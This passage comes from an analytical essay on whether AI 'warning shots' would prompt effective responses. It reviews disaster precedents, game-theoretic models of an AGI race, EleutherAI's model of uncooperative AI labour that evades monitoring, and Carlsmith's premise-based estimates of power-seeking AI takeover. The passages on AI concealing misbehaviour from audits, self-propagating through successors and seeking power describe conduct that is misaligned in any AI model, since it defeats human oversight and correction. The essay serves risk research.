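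Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, thought Soares had focused on the wrong audience. Both thought a warning shot would be valuable mainly for its effect on AI companies, which might move staff to safety work or adopt particular safeguards without waiting for a law. Company leaders did react to the Hugging Face hack; Dario Amodei cited it when he called for a coordinated slowdown, according to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. A forecast that considers only legislation would omit such responses, though competition gives each company reasons to restrain itself less than it promises.

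### Disasters that changed the rules

Aviation and nuclear power offer some examples of warnings that led to action. On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Officials were already studying how to modernise air traffic control, so a response was partly prepared. Even so, Congress did not create the Federal Aviation Agency until August 1958, after two more collisions between airliners and military jets that spring. The agency was given authority over both civil and military air traffic and, now called the Federal Aviation Administration, still regulates American flying.

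Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted a convention requiring states to notify one another of nuclear accidents that might affect other countries. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which obliges states to regulate their reactors in certain ways, followed in 1994, eight years after the accident. Perhaps governments agreed on notification so quickly because it required little of them. This suggests that a duty to report AI incidents could come long before any limit on training.

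These disasters had causes that investigators could find and engineers could fix. Yudkowsky and Soares stress this in their account of Apollo 1, whose crew died in a fire on the ground in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft, traced the probable causes to damaged wiring, a leaking coolant line and a cabin full of pure oxygen, and changed the design. AI developers cannot yet explain a model's misbehaviour in comparable detail, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. This contrast holds for repair, but governments can restrict a technology without understanding exactly why it failed, just as they could close a reactor before finishing the inquiry.

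A handful of analogies cannot give a precise probability. A forecaster who starts from a uniform prior and counts two serious responses in four comparable disasters should put the chance of a serious response next time at 50%, with a 90% range from about 19% to 81%. Even this assumes that the four are a fair sample, and people may remember some disasters because new rules followed. A broader hackathon paper by James, Dharmadhikari and Leklem covers 21 biosecurity events and finds that people usually recognised the warning but rarely turned it into binding rules. It was done quickly, but it at least includes events that most people have forgotten.

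Success is also hard to define. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a study of strategic surprise, argues that the outcomes of warnings lie on a spectrum between full success and full failure. The response to the Colonial Pipeline attack counts as a success if the aim was to make pipeline operators report attacks, but as a failure if it was to stop ransomware. Precedents can refute the claim that governments always respond to disasters, or that they never do. They also show which features tend to help, such as a clear cause and a prepared remedy, but they cannot establish whether those features will be present in the case of AI.

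### Responses that miss the takeover risk

A strong response may still be aimed at the wrong danger. In Yudkowsky and Soares's bioweapon example, AI companies blame misuse and offer better AI as the remedy. They cite the American invasion of Iraq as a precedent. The attacks of 11 September 2001 came from a terrorist group based mainly in Afghanistan, but some officials already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government and used the opportunity. They add that this could also work in favour of AI safety, if politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence used a minor accident to do it. *Preparing for a warning shot* makes a related case for drafting rules early, because pauses and mandatory oversight that look politically impossible now may become open to discussion once people are reacting to a demonstrated failure.

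In the worked example, a serious response always halved the risk. Suppose instead that only half of serious responses halve it, while the other half speed up AI development and raise the risk by a fifth. The average response then removes only 15% of the risk. With a 60% chance of a warning in time and a 40% chance of a serious response, the total risk falls from 10% to about 9.6%, compared with 8.8% before. A forecaster who expects governments to do something drastic may therefore be right to expect little reduction in takeover risk.

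Measures aimed at the wrong threat can still help against takeover. Better security for power grids would hinder a misaligned system as well as a criminal, and screening synthetic DNA orders would make it harder for either to obtain a pathogen.

Early false alarms may also teach people to ignore later, better-founded warnings. *The Lemoine Effect*, from If Anyone Builds It, names this problem after Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer whom people ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. It argues that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm first, before the technology justifies it. Others rightly dismiss the alarm, then keep dismissing it as the technology improves.

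Some of this dismissal is reasonable. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that AI has become dangerous, that real danger would set off an alarm 90% of the time, and that alarms also occur 30% of the time when there is no danger. An alarm should raise their estimate to 25%. If they learn that the false-alarm rate is actually 60%, the next alarm should raise it from 10% to only about 14%. But they would be wrong to keep starting from 10% after AI has become much more capable. If the starting point should now be 30%, an alarm should raise their estimate to 39%, even with the 60% false-alarm rate.

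Events in 2026 count against a strong version of the effect, in which earlier alarms stop the public from noticing later ones. Hinton left Google with a warning in 2023 and Kokotajlo left OpenAI with one in 2024, yet Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 drew far more attention. Noahpinion gives no definite reason, but suggests the Hugging Face hack, a famous mathematical result or simply the increase in AI's abilities.

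### Institutional change and the time to respond

The arguments so far mostly treat a warning as useful if it leads people to restrain AI development. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, focus instead on how institutions could change. They regard AI as a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how soon it transforms society. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so they ask how institutions could test drugs faster. They criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. They also criticise those who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle, among whom they count both AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics. Narayanan and Kapoor set out the underlying view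 in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

Kapoor and colleagues see alignment as one defence among many, and think resilience, the most neglected, should become central. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines a closely related idea, adaptation, as reducing the harm expected once a given AI capability has spread to a given extent. The MIRI team worries that a warning will lead to resilience instead of restraint, but Kapoor and colleagues would welcome greater resilience. Resilience also depends less on attribution, since a water utility that can run its pumps by hand is safer whether the next attack comes from a criminal, a state or a misaligned model.

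Resilience could also lengthen the response window, because stronger defences raise the level of capability AI needs before a takeover would probably succeed. The faster AI progresses, though, the less time this adds.

Slow adoption may also give people more time, if a takeover requires AI systems to control factories and weapons that organisations are slow to hand over. But legislatures and regulators are organisations too, and change slowly for the same reasons. A system that spreads by hacking also does not have to wait for anyone to adopt it. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warns that an out-of-control swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. He wants developers to slow down now, until they have the security and governance to stop when it matters most.

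Of the four precedents, the order to pipeline operators and the nuclear notification convention would have fit within a one-year window, but the aviation agency and the reactor safety convention would not. All four would have fit within ten years. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they plan to test it repeatedly with long, open-ended research tasks rather than simply assume the longer window. In their first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that AI agents had written. If reviewers begin to accept such papers, governments will have reason to plan for the shorter window and draft their rules before the warning comes.

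## Formal models of racing and of detecting misbehaviour

A government with its rules ready may still hesitate to apply them if it expects a rival to carry on. Two recent mathematical models address what would happen after a warning. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) examines whether competitors would want to slow down, and *Dynamical models of AI governability* (David Johnston, EleutherAI, 2026) examines whether people could find and repair misbehaviour fast enough.

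### A race in which the size of the disaster cancels out

In Tan's model, two countries race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The country that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. A working AGI is worth V and costs I to build, and the follower gets a share S of its value. The AGI is aligned with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is misaligned, a global disaster costs each country D. The expected payoffs are

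leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A country is indifferent between the two roles when these are equal. The disaster term, (1 − π)D, is the same on both sides and cancels, which leaves

V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

If AGI is worth more than this, each country would rather lead than follow, however large D is. Holding back doesn't protect a country, because it suffers just as much if its rival's AGI goes wrong. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that refrains from attacking can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reluctant the country is to strike.

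Suppose I = 1, V = 4, D = 20 and π = 0.8, and the winner takes everything, so S = 0. Leading is worth 3.2 − 4 − 1 = −1.8 and following is worth −4. A warning shot then convinces both countries that a disaster would be twice as bad, so D = 40. Leading is now worth −5.8 and following −8. Both are worse than before, but leading is still better by 2.2, and countries still race when V is above 1.25.

A country that ignored its rival would deploy only if the leader's payoff were positive, which requires AGI to be worth at least 6.25 before the warning and 11.25 after it. Tan calls the range between 1.25 and this threshold the suicide region, where countries race even though they expect to lose by doing so. The warning widens this region but does not slow any country down.

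Tan lists as a limitation the assumption that a disaster would harm both countries equally. D cancels even without this assumption, because each country compares its own loss as leader with its own loss as follower. The result does require that disaster be equally likely whoever deploys, and that someone be certain to deploy.

### Warnings that speed up the race or slow it down

Developers often believe that they are more careful than their rivals. If a country puts its own chance of producing an aligned AGI at π₁ and its rival's at π₂, and the winner takes everything, leading beats following by

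π₁V − I + D(π₁ − π₂)

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. It brings D back into the decision, but a worse disaster makes racing more attractive, because the country wants to deploy before a rival it considers more reckless. With π₁ = 0.80 and π₂ = 0.75, a D of 10 halves the value of AGI at which the country races, from 1.25 to about 0.63. A D of 20 lowers it to zero, so the country would deploy a worthless AGI just to stop its rival from going first. A warning that raises estimates of D therefore accelerates the race if each side thinks it is the safer one.

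The same formula implies that a warning can slow a country down if it makes the country less confident in its own safety. If the two probabilities are swapped, so that the country thinks its rival is five points safer, then with D = 20 it races only if AGI is worth more than about 2.7. Doubling D raises this threshold to 4. The effect of a warning therefore depends on whose model failed, and on whether its developer blames its own methods or methods that everyone uses.

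A warning may also lower everybody's estimate of π. This seems more likely than a change in D, since people already know that losing control of the world would be bad. If π falls from 0.8 to 0.4 for both countries, the prize is less likely to materialise and the racing threshold doubles to 2.5. Tan's conclusion that warnings fail applies only to warnings that change beliefs about the size of the disaster.

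Lead time matters too. In the model, the chance of alignment is π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is the rate at which that research succeeds. Suppose λ is 0.2 a year, and one country is ready to deploy after eight years of research while its rival needs ten. If the leader holds back and the rival deploys two years later, the chance of alignment will have risen from about 80% to 86%. Because waiting reduces the risk, D no longer cancels. The leader's threshold is about 2.9 when D is 20 and 4.6 when D is 40, so if AGI is worth 4, a warning that raised D from 20 to 40 would persuade the leader to wait. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which a front-runner that fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway may pause, while near-equal rivals tend to race.

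### Would the rival deploy anyway?

Tan compares leading with following, where a follower is a country whose rival has deployed, so the comparison leaves out the case in which both hold back. In the example, each country would then get zero, which is better than −1.8. A RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, includes that case. Each country chooses a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to build AGI receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first drops from one half to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

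When the rival accelerates, a country bears the loss c whatever it does, so c cancels, as D does. When the rival holds back, accelerating brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) and a loss of c. If A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the gain is 16. If both countries believe that c is 10, each does better by accelerating whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement to hold back would be unstable. If a warning raises their estimate of c to 25, neither wants to accelerate while the other holds back, so mutual restraint becomes stable. Mutual acceleration remains stable too, so each country still needs to be sure that the other will hold back.

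Under this model, a warning can make an agreement possible without bringing it about. According to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, if a disaster is n times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint is stable once the chance of disaster exceeds 1/(1 + n). This threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, as summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), low shared risk sustains perpetual racing and high shared risk rules it out, while hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to pace themselves.

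Tan's cancellation thus fits countries that each regard the other's deployment as inevitable. Whether they would still think so after a frightening public failure is a political question outside the scope of the algebra.

The winner-takes-all assumption is also disputed. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that the winner of the race may not gain a decisive advantage over the losers. Setting S at 0.25 in Tan's formula doubles the racing threshold from 1.25 to 2.5, but D still cancels. A smaller gap between winning and losing therefore makes countries less inclined to race in general, but no more responsive to warnings.

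### Changing the payoffs

Tan concludes that a warning will help only if it is severe enough to make governments change the payoffs. They could charge a private penalty P to whoever deploys a misaligned AGI. Because only the leader pays, the penalty does not cancel, and the racing threshold becomes

V = (I + (1 − π)P) / ((1 − 2S)π)

With S = 0, a penalty of 2D raises the threshold to the level a planner who counted both countries' losses would choose (11.25 in the original example). Nobody can collect a penalty after a takeover, so Tan wants developers to post the money beforehand and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate.

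That trigger does not match the equation, in which the developer pays the penalty only when the AGI is misaligned. If an uncertified developer always forfeits its deposit, a deposit of 2(1 − π)D has the same effect. In the example, that is 8 instead of 40. No developer could raise either sum if D stands for the ruin of the world. Tan accepts this and suggests sizing deposits for survivable disasters, since even a partial deposit raises the threshold. A developer that expected total dominance might still forfeit the money willingly.

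The alternative is to share the gains, for instance through a windfall clause, which is an advance promise to distribute the profits of AGI. In the example, the threshold reaches 11.25 if the follower receives about 44% of the value. After a warning that doubled D, the follower would need 47% for the threshold to reach the planner's new, higher one. With an equal split, nobody gains by going first. The promise would be hard to enforce, because a winner as dominant as Tan assumes could break it. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), which builds on Tan's model, proposes a voluntary scheme that would use proceeds of the race to fund faster safety research, which would raise λ.

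Verification helps while the rival is far behind, because the leading country can confirm that it has time to be careful. But a country that sees its rival about to win may rush out an unsafe system, so Tan recommends combining verification with sharing.

### EleutherAI's model of the oversight race

Johnston models the work of building the next generation of AI, which people do at first and AI systems increasingly do themselves. The model leaves out rivalry and holds safety policy fixed. Cooperative AI labour supports human oversight and tends to produce successors that do the same. Uncooperative labour does things that a sufficiently mature later audit would flag as misbehaviour, and it tends to produce uncooperative successors. Johnston classifies behaviour task by task, so one AI system can contribute both kinds of labour.

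Uncooperative labour grows through leakage and self-propagation. Leakage occurs when people or cooperative systems accidentally produce uncooperative AI, for example through a badly designed training task. Self-propagation occurs when uncooperative AI reproduces its own traits in its successors. Monitoring technology, the accumulated tools for detecting and fixing known kinds of misbehaviour, counteracts both. Evasion makes monitoring less effective, and includes deliberate concealment and the new blind spots that appear as AI systems grow larger and stranger.

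Let u be the uncooperative share of AI labour and h the amount of human labour relative to AI labour. X is the fraction of misbehaviour that developers have learned to fix. The equations for labour are

G = k(1 − u + h) + ru

U = (1 − X)G

T = 1 − u + h + ru − δXG

u′ = γ(U/T − u)

h′ = −h

G is new uncooperative work before any correction, U is what remains after correction, and T is all new work. Some corrections, such as retraining, turn bad work into good, while others, such as blocking an output, destroy a fraction δ of it. In the fourth equation, the uncooperative share of existing labour moves towards the uncooperative share of new work. A prime marks the rate of change as AI labour grows, and one unit of "time" is the period in which AI labour multiplies by e, about 2.7. Human labour stays constant, so it shrinks relative to AI labour.

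Three stocks determine X: known but unfixed problems b, fixed problems s, and evasion e. From here on, e denotes evasion, no longer the mathematical constant.

b′ = m(1 − u + h)/T − ρb − b

s′ = ρb − s

e′ = n + vmu/T − e

X = s/(b + s + e)

Here m is the rate of new monitoring, and n is the rate at which blind spots arise unintentionally. The fraction of misbehaviour that developers observe is (b + s)/(b + s + e), which is larger than X because they have to observe a problem before they can fix it. These equations use one leakage rate for people and AI and assume that both are equally good at monitoring, as Johnston does in his central estimate. The full version allows the two to differ.

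| Quantity | Central value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Uncooperative share, u | 5% at the start | About 2.5% observed in company tests and monitoring, divided by the observed fraction |
| Observed fraction | 50% | Monitoring experiments that caught about 30–90%, and detection rates in cybersecurity |
| Human labour, h | 5 at the start | A discounted guess that AI speeds up developers by 20% |
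| Leakage, k | 0.062 | Solved so that today's uncooperative share is roughly steady |
| Self-propagation, r | 1 | Assumption that neither pool reproduces better |
| Fix rate, ρ | 1.27 | Known misbehaviour halved about every four months in Anthropic's audits |
| Evasion advantage, v | 2 | Judgement that uncooperative AI would try harder to hide |
| Destroyed work, δ | 0.7 | Rough guess; results depend on it only weakly |
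| Turnover, γ | 1.75 | Pace of major model releases |

### One step of the model

A step of 0.1 time units is about three weeks if AI labour doubles every five months, as Johnston assumes. Human and cooperative AI labour initially total 5.95 and leak 0.062 × 5.95 ≈ 0.37 units of uncooperative work. Existing uncooperative AI adds 0.05, making 0.42. Developers have fixed about 28% of problems, which leaves 0.30 units out of 5.92 units of new work, or 5.1%. The uncooperative share rises by 0.1 × 1.75 × (0.051 − 0.050), to about 5.02%. Evasion grows by about 0.2%, h falls from 5 to roughly 4.5, and the next step starts from the updated values.

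The uncooperative share of new work barely changes at first, because Johnston chose the leakage rate to make the present stable, but it rises as AI replaces people. With the other values unchanged, it would be 6.3% once AI does as much work as people, and 8% once people do none. Uncooperative AI's own reproduction supplies less than 1% of all work today, but the human labour that dilutes it will shrink.

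On the central path, the uncooperative share eventually settles at about 25%. By then, fewer cooperative systems are building monitors and more uncooperative ones are working on evasion, so the fraction fixed has fallen from 28% to about 19%. According to Johnston's companion post, *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, if uncooperative work propagated only 3–4% more effectively, its share would grow until it took over completely.

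The 25% is a share of AI labour, not the probability of AI takeover. Johnston treats any share above 10% as high risk. He also trusts the equations less above that level, because a large uncooperative pool might attack the cooperative one instead of hiding from it. On the central path, the share passes 10% when AI does about ten times as much work as people, roughly 1.4 years after it does the same amount.

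### How far the results spread

Johnston also ran the model many times with seven of the parameters drawn at random from wide ranges, and the uncooperative share ended below 10% in 35% of runs. This figure depends on the ranges he chose, which are mostly uniform, so it measures the model's sensitivity and is a poor guide to the odds. When he let leakage and self-propagation fluctuate over time, only 20–29% of runs ended well, because a brief surge of uncooperative AI can do permanent harm while a brief lull brings little lasting benefit.

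On the central path, the share would stay below 10% if leakage were halved, self-propagation were 30% weaker, monitoring effort were tripled, or known problems were fixed six times as fast. Faster fixing alone cannot bring the share much below 8%, because developers can fix only the problems they have noticed.

The largest uncertainty is whether today's misbehaviour is self-propagating. Johnston calibrates the model as if all of it were, because he expects misbehaviour to become better at spreading, but he acknowledges that almost none of it is self-propagating now. If only a tenth were, the uncooperative share would end at about 1.5%. Nobody has measured this fraction, so the headline result could be more than ten times too high. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a shorter introduction to the model, says the most important thing to understand is the effect of misbehaviour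 that no longer depends on human help.

Takeoff speed drops out of the equations, much as D drops out of Tan's. Fast and slow takeoffs pass through the same sequence of shares at different rates. But this holds only if developers fix problems faster as AI speeds up. Johnston obtained the fix rate by dividing a five-month doubling time by a four-month half-life for known misbehaviour. If AI labour doubled every two and a half months while fixes took as long as before, the fix rate would halve, and a fix rate below the central value leads to complete takeover. I therefore put little weight on the claim that takeoff speed does not matter.

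### Early-warning zones and response lags

In a companion post, Johnston proposes using a model like this to steer AI development, somewhat as a thermostat controls a heating system. In the green zone, takeover risk is low and measurements are reliable, both by a comfortable margin. In the orange zone, both are still true but the margin has shrunk, so companies or governments must act to return to green. In the red zone, the risk is too high or the measurements are failing.

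The system is not guaranteed to detect the red zone, where uncooperative AI may be strong enough to corrupt the readings, so it has to raise the alarm in the orange zone. This works only if crossing the orange zone takes longer than measuring the problem and then responding. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the orange zone runs from 6% to 10% and the uncooperative share rises by half a percentage point a month. Crossing it would take eight months, just long enough for three months of auditing and four months of response. If the share rose twice as fast, the response would be finished three months too late.

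Audits of current models miss an unknown amount of misbehaviour, so Johnston suggests preserving old models and re-examining them with newer methods. If each new method finds more misbehaviour in the same model, the original audit missed a lot. Once new methods stop finding more, people have a fair estimate of the total. Scores in Anthropic's reports tend to rise when newer audits examine the same model, as the equations imply. A commenter on the companion post noted that a rising count may also reflect more false alarms, so auditors need to track how often they flag innocent behaviour. Re-examination also takes time, so Johnston suggests letting older, better-understood systems do the work of developing new AI.

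Patient misaligned systems that wait for a rare opportunity are the hardest case. Johnston argues that as long as they are few, they cannot sabotage enough research to keep others from discovering them. His argument is plausible if developers start in the green zone, as he assumes.

The random runs suggest that observed misbehaviour partly predicts the outcome. Overall, 35% of runs end well. The share is 60% among runs where observed misbehaviour is no higher than today's when AI first does as much work as people, and 29% among runs where it is higher. Sudden failures are easier to see than gradual ones because uncooperative AI needs time to develop new ways of hiding, so observed misbehaviour jumps at first. A gradual failure may cause no such jump. For every good path in Johnston's sample, there was a bad one on which observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good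 path's level indefinitely.

### What either model would need to yield a probability

Tan's and Johnston's models each cover part of the response formula. Tan's concerns the chance of a serious response given a warning, and Johnston's concerns whether the warning comes in time and how much a given response would achieve. The effort that safety requires links the two models. Johnston's central path needs about three times the monitoring effort, which a developer level with its rivals may refuse to make. Published readings from a trusted early-warning system could make it easier for rivals to agree, since Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation depends on rivals sharing a view of the danger.

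To get a probability from Tan's model, a forecaster would need to know when countries will deploy. The chance of disaster at deployment is e^(−λτ), so two more years of safety research multiply it by e^(−2λ). That cuts the risk by a third if λ is 0.2 a year, but by less than a tenth if λ is 0.05. Nobody has measured λ, and safety research may not reduce risk at a steady rate. The forecaster would also need estimates of how far apart the competitors are and what their leaders believe about each other's safety, plus a theory of timing, which Tan leaves for future research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* begins the calibration by splitting the incentive to race into parts, including one due to shared danger and one due to the contest itself, and estimating the size of each.

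Johnston's model lacks a link between the uncooperative share and the chance of takeover. A 20% share made up of careless shortcuts is much less dangerous than one made up of systems working together. The model would also need measured rates of leakage and self-propagation, and a rule for how companies change their safety effort as the readings change. Johnston puts little weight on the outputs as predictions, but his equations imply that the trend in observed misbehaviour will bend upward as AI takes over the work of building AI, unless developers put in more effort. On his central estimate, AI labour will equal human labour within about a year, so the 2027 audits should provide an early test.

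## Estimates built premise by premise

Neither Tan's model of the race nor Johnston's model of oversight yields a probability of takeover. To get one, forecasters often split the path to disaster into steps, estimate how likely each step is given the earlier ones, and multiply the probabilities. Carlsmith (2021) did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, with enough detail for others to dispute each number. He gave a separate probability to the step at which people fail to contain a misaligned system. His figures and most of his reviewers' date from 2021 to 2023, so they are evidence of how people reasoned then rather than current forecasts.

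### Carlsmith's six premises

The report concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do if they gained power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true and covers the period to 2070.

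| Premise | Probability | Human responses it allows for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | Few; mainly a forecast of technical progress |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Few |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do |
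| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Developer caution, regulation and reactions to warning shots |
| 5. This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | Correction after serious failures |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | None |

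The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5.1%

Premise 5 is that takeover happens, so the estimate for takeover is the product of the first five premises' probabilities, 5.4%. Carlsmith said he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for routes to disaster that do not fit the premises. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

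### Where developers and governments come in

Premise 3 depends partly on precautions, because a system's behaviour depends on its circumstances as well as its aims. A firm can safely hire a contractor who cares only about money if it keeps him away from the company bank account. AI control applies the same idea to AI systems. Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to expose many problems before release. He also thought companies had strong commercial reasons to avoid disasters. The 737 MAX crashes, for example, cost Boeing about $20 billion in direct costs.

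He worried more about systems that behave well enough in tests to be very useful. He compared them to genetically engineered chimpanzees, cleverer than people, that design vaccines in return for food. Scientists might keep them safely in a laboratory at first, but in a pandemic someone would want to use them more widely, and anyone who refused would fall behind.

Warning shots first appear in premise 4. Carlsmith expected a good number before any trillion-dollar failure, so such a failure would mean people had responded inadequately to those warnings. This was one reason he put the premise's probability at 65% rather than higher.

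Premise 5 covers correction itself. Correction may be easy, as when a laboratory notices that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. It is much harder once a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. A frightening incident might also lead to recalls, treaties or bans that previously seemed out of the question. Carlsmith noted that several countries cut back nuclear power after accidents and that people have largely left human cloning alone. He cited climate change as a counterexample. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and senior politicians began to discuss it in the late 1960s, yet emissions were still a growing problem when he wrote.

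### What the credit for correction is worth

If premise 5, that a very damaging failure would grow into permanent disempowerment, were set at 100%, the total would rise from 5.1% to 12.8%. Doubt about this premise therefore lowers the estimate by 60%, or nearly eight percentage points.

Only part of the 60-point doubt about premise 5 comes from deliberate correction. A system might hack better than any human and still lack the computing power, money or factories it needs. Several misaligned systems might get in one another's way. People might end up sharing power with systems they cannot remove, which Carlsmith considered a dire outcome but not a complete loss of power. The process might also be unfinished in 2070. As an illustration, if deliberate correction accounted for half of the doubt, premise 5 would be 70% without it and the total would be 9%, so correction would lower the total by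 about four points.

The recalculation also misses the responses counted in premise 4. Setting premises 4 and 5 both to 100% gives a total of 19.8%, though this again removes doubts unrelated to safeguards. The choice of which premise to count responses under can make a large difference to the recalculation. One anonymous reviewer, a software engineer on an AI research team, expected warning shots and the reactions to them to prevent very damaging failures, and so gave premise 4 only 10%. The engineer gave premise 5 90%, so setting it to 100% raises their total by only a ninth, even though confidence in human responses is a large part of why that total is low. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher who also reviewed the report, suggested treating warning shots as a separate variable.

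### The reviewers' numbers

Open Philanthropy asked reviewers to assess the report and give probabilities for the same premises, including Soares, Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland, the philosopher David Thorstad and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the questions to superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. Multiplying each forecaster's answers separates the chance of a very damaging failure from the chance that it grows into a takeover.

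| Forecaster | Trillion-dollar failure by 2070 (premises 1–4) | Growth into permanent disempowerment (premise 5) | Takeover by 2070 (premises 1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 73% | 95% | 69% |
| Kokotajlo | 47% | 95% | 44% |
| Lifland | 39% | 80% | 32% |
| Carlsmith | 14% | 40% | 5.4% |
| Anonymous engineer | 3.6% | 90% | 3.2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 5.2% | 20% | 1.0% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
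| Thorstad | 0.0045% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

Aschenbrenner thought correction would be fairly easy unless AI improved explosively or many systems kept up a coordinated deception for a long time. Outside those cases, he expected people to have help from AI, better cybersecurity and control over computing power. Kokotajlo replied, in effect, that much of this optimism depends on getting suitable warning shots, and that there are many ways not to get them. Rohin Shah worked through the premises himself in the Alignment Newsletter and estimated 3%, or 4% after he reconsidered premise 4. His estimate was slightly lower than Carlsmith's, mainly because he was more optimistic about remedies, but he called the difference tiny compared with the overall uncertainty.

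Thorstad's very low total has little to do with safeguards. He gave premise 3 a probability of 0.1%, and he still rejects the reasoning behind it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the case for takeover needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different goals would all have reason to seek power. He finds that none of the leading defences establishes a strong enough version. If he is right, better correction can hardly change the estimate, because there is almost no risk to remove.

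### Soares on a squandered warning

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argued that correction would barely reduce the risk. He said that a system able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone falls within a narrow range of ability, which AI might cross in a weekend. His argument rests on the view, which Yudkowsky shares, that danger does not grow in proportion to ability. Carlsmith answered that the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and then improved for years.

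Soares also expected people to waste any warning, as he thought they had wasted the one from COVID-19. Carlsmith found the comparison with gain-of-function research fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong reactions to the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island accidents. He imagined an AI that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before governments stopped it by switching off the internet. After that, he expected research bans and even threats to bomb large computing clusters. Soares conceded that this disaster might be enough to provoke such a response, but thought AI was unlikely to stop at that level of destruction, so the two disagreed about governments largely because they disagreed about which disasters are likely.

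They also disagreed about how developers would respond to warning signs. If a company caught its system drafting plans to kill everyone, Soares expected it to retrain the system until the plans no longer appeared and then carry on. Carlsmith expected far more alarm if the company's leaders saw such a plan themselves, though he was less sure about subtler signs. He also thought that bureaucracy and fear of new technology would slow deployment.

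### Lifland on lasting safety

Lifland thought the wording of the premises led people to underestimate the danger. A forecaster who is asked about premise 5 naturally pictures a particular system going wrong and wonders whether people would stop it. Even if they did, another developer might release a similar system the following year, so humanity is safe only once nobody is going to release a misaligned system that can take over.

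If ten serious failures occur in sequence and people independently have a 90% chance of containing each one, the chance of containing all ten is 35%. To match the 60% chance of avoiding disempowerment in Carlsmith's premise 5, people would have to contain each failure with 95% probability. Matching the superforecasters' 95% would require 99.5%. Assuming independence may be too pessimistic, since people can learn from each failure and prevent some of the later ones, but later systems will probably be harder to contain.

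Carlsmith agreed that a world in which nobody deploys such systems is important, and that he might have stressed it more. He did not want to estimate the chance of a good future in general, which would also have meant forecasting human misuse of AI and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland's point still holds, because even a forecaster who cares only about takeover has to know whether a contained failure ends the danger or postpones it.

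### The superforecasters

*Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, October 2023) compares the superforecasters' answers with Carlsmith's own. The superforecasters first answered alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and updated their forecasts in May 2023. Their probabilities were higher than Carlsmith's for the first three premises (80%, 90% and 58%) and lower for the last three (25%, 5% and 40%).

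The superforecasters' differences with Carlsmith over the first four premises nearly cancel out, so their estimates imply about a 10% chance of a trillion-dollar failure, compared with 14% for his. They disagreed much more about premise 5, with Carlsmith expecting two in five such failures to end in permanent disempowerment and the superforecasters expecting one in twenty. The superforecasters' low figure for premise 6 does not affect the chance of takeover, and Carlsmith regarded that premise as largely a matter of ethics.

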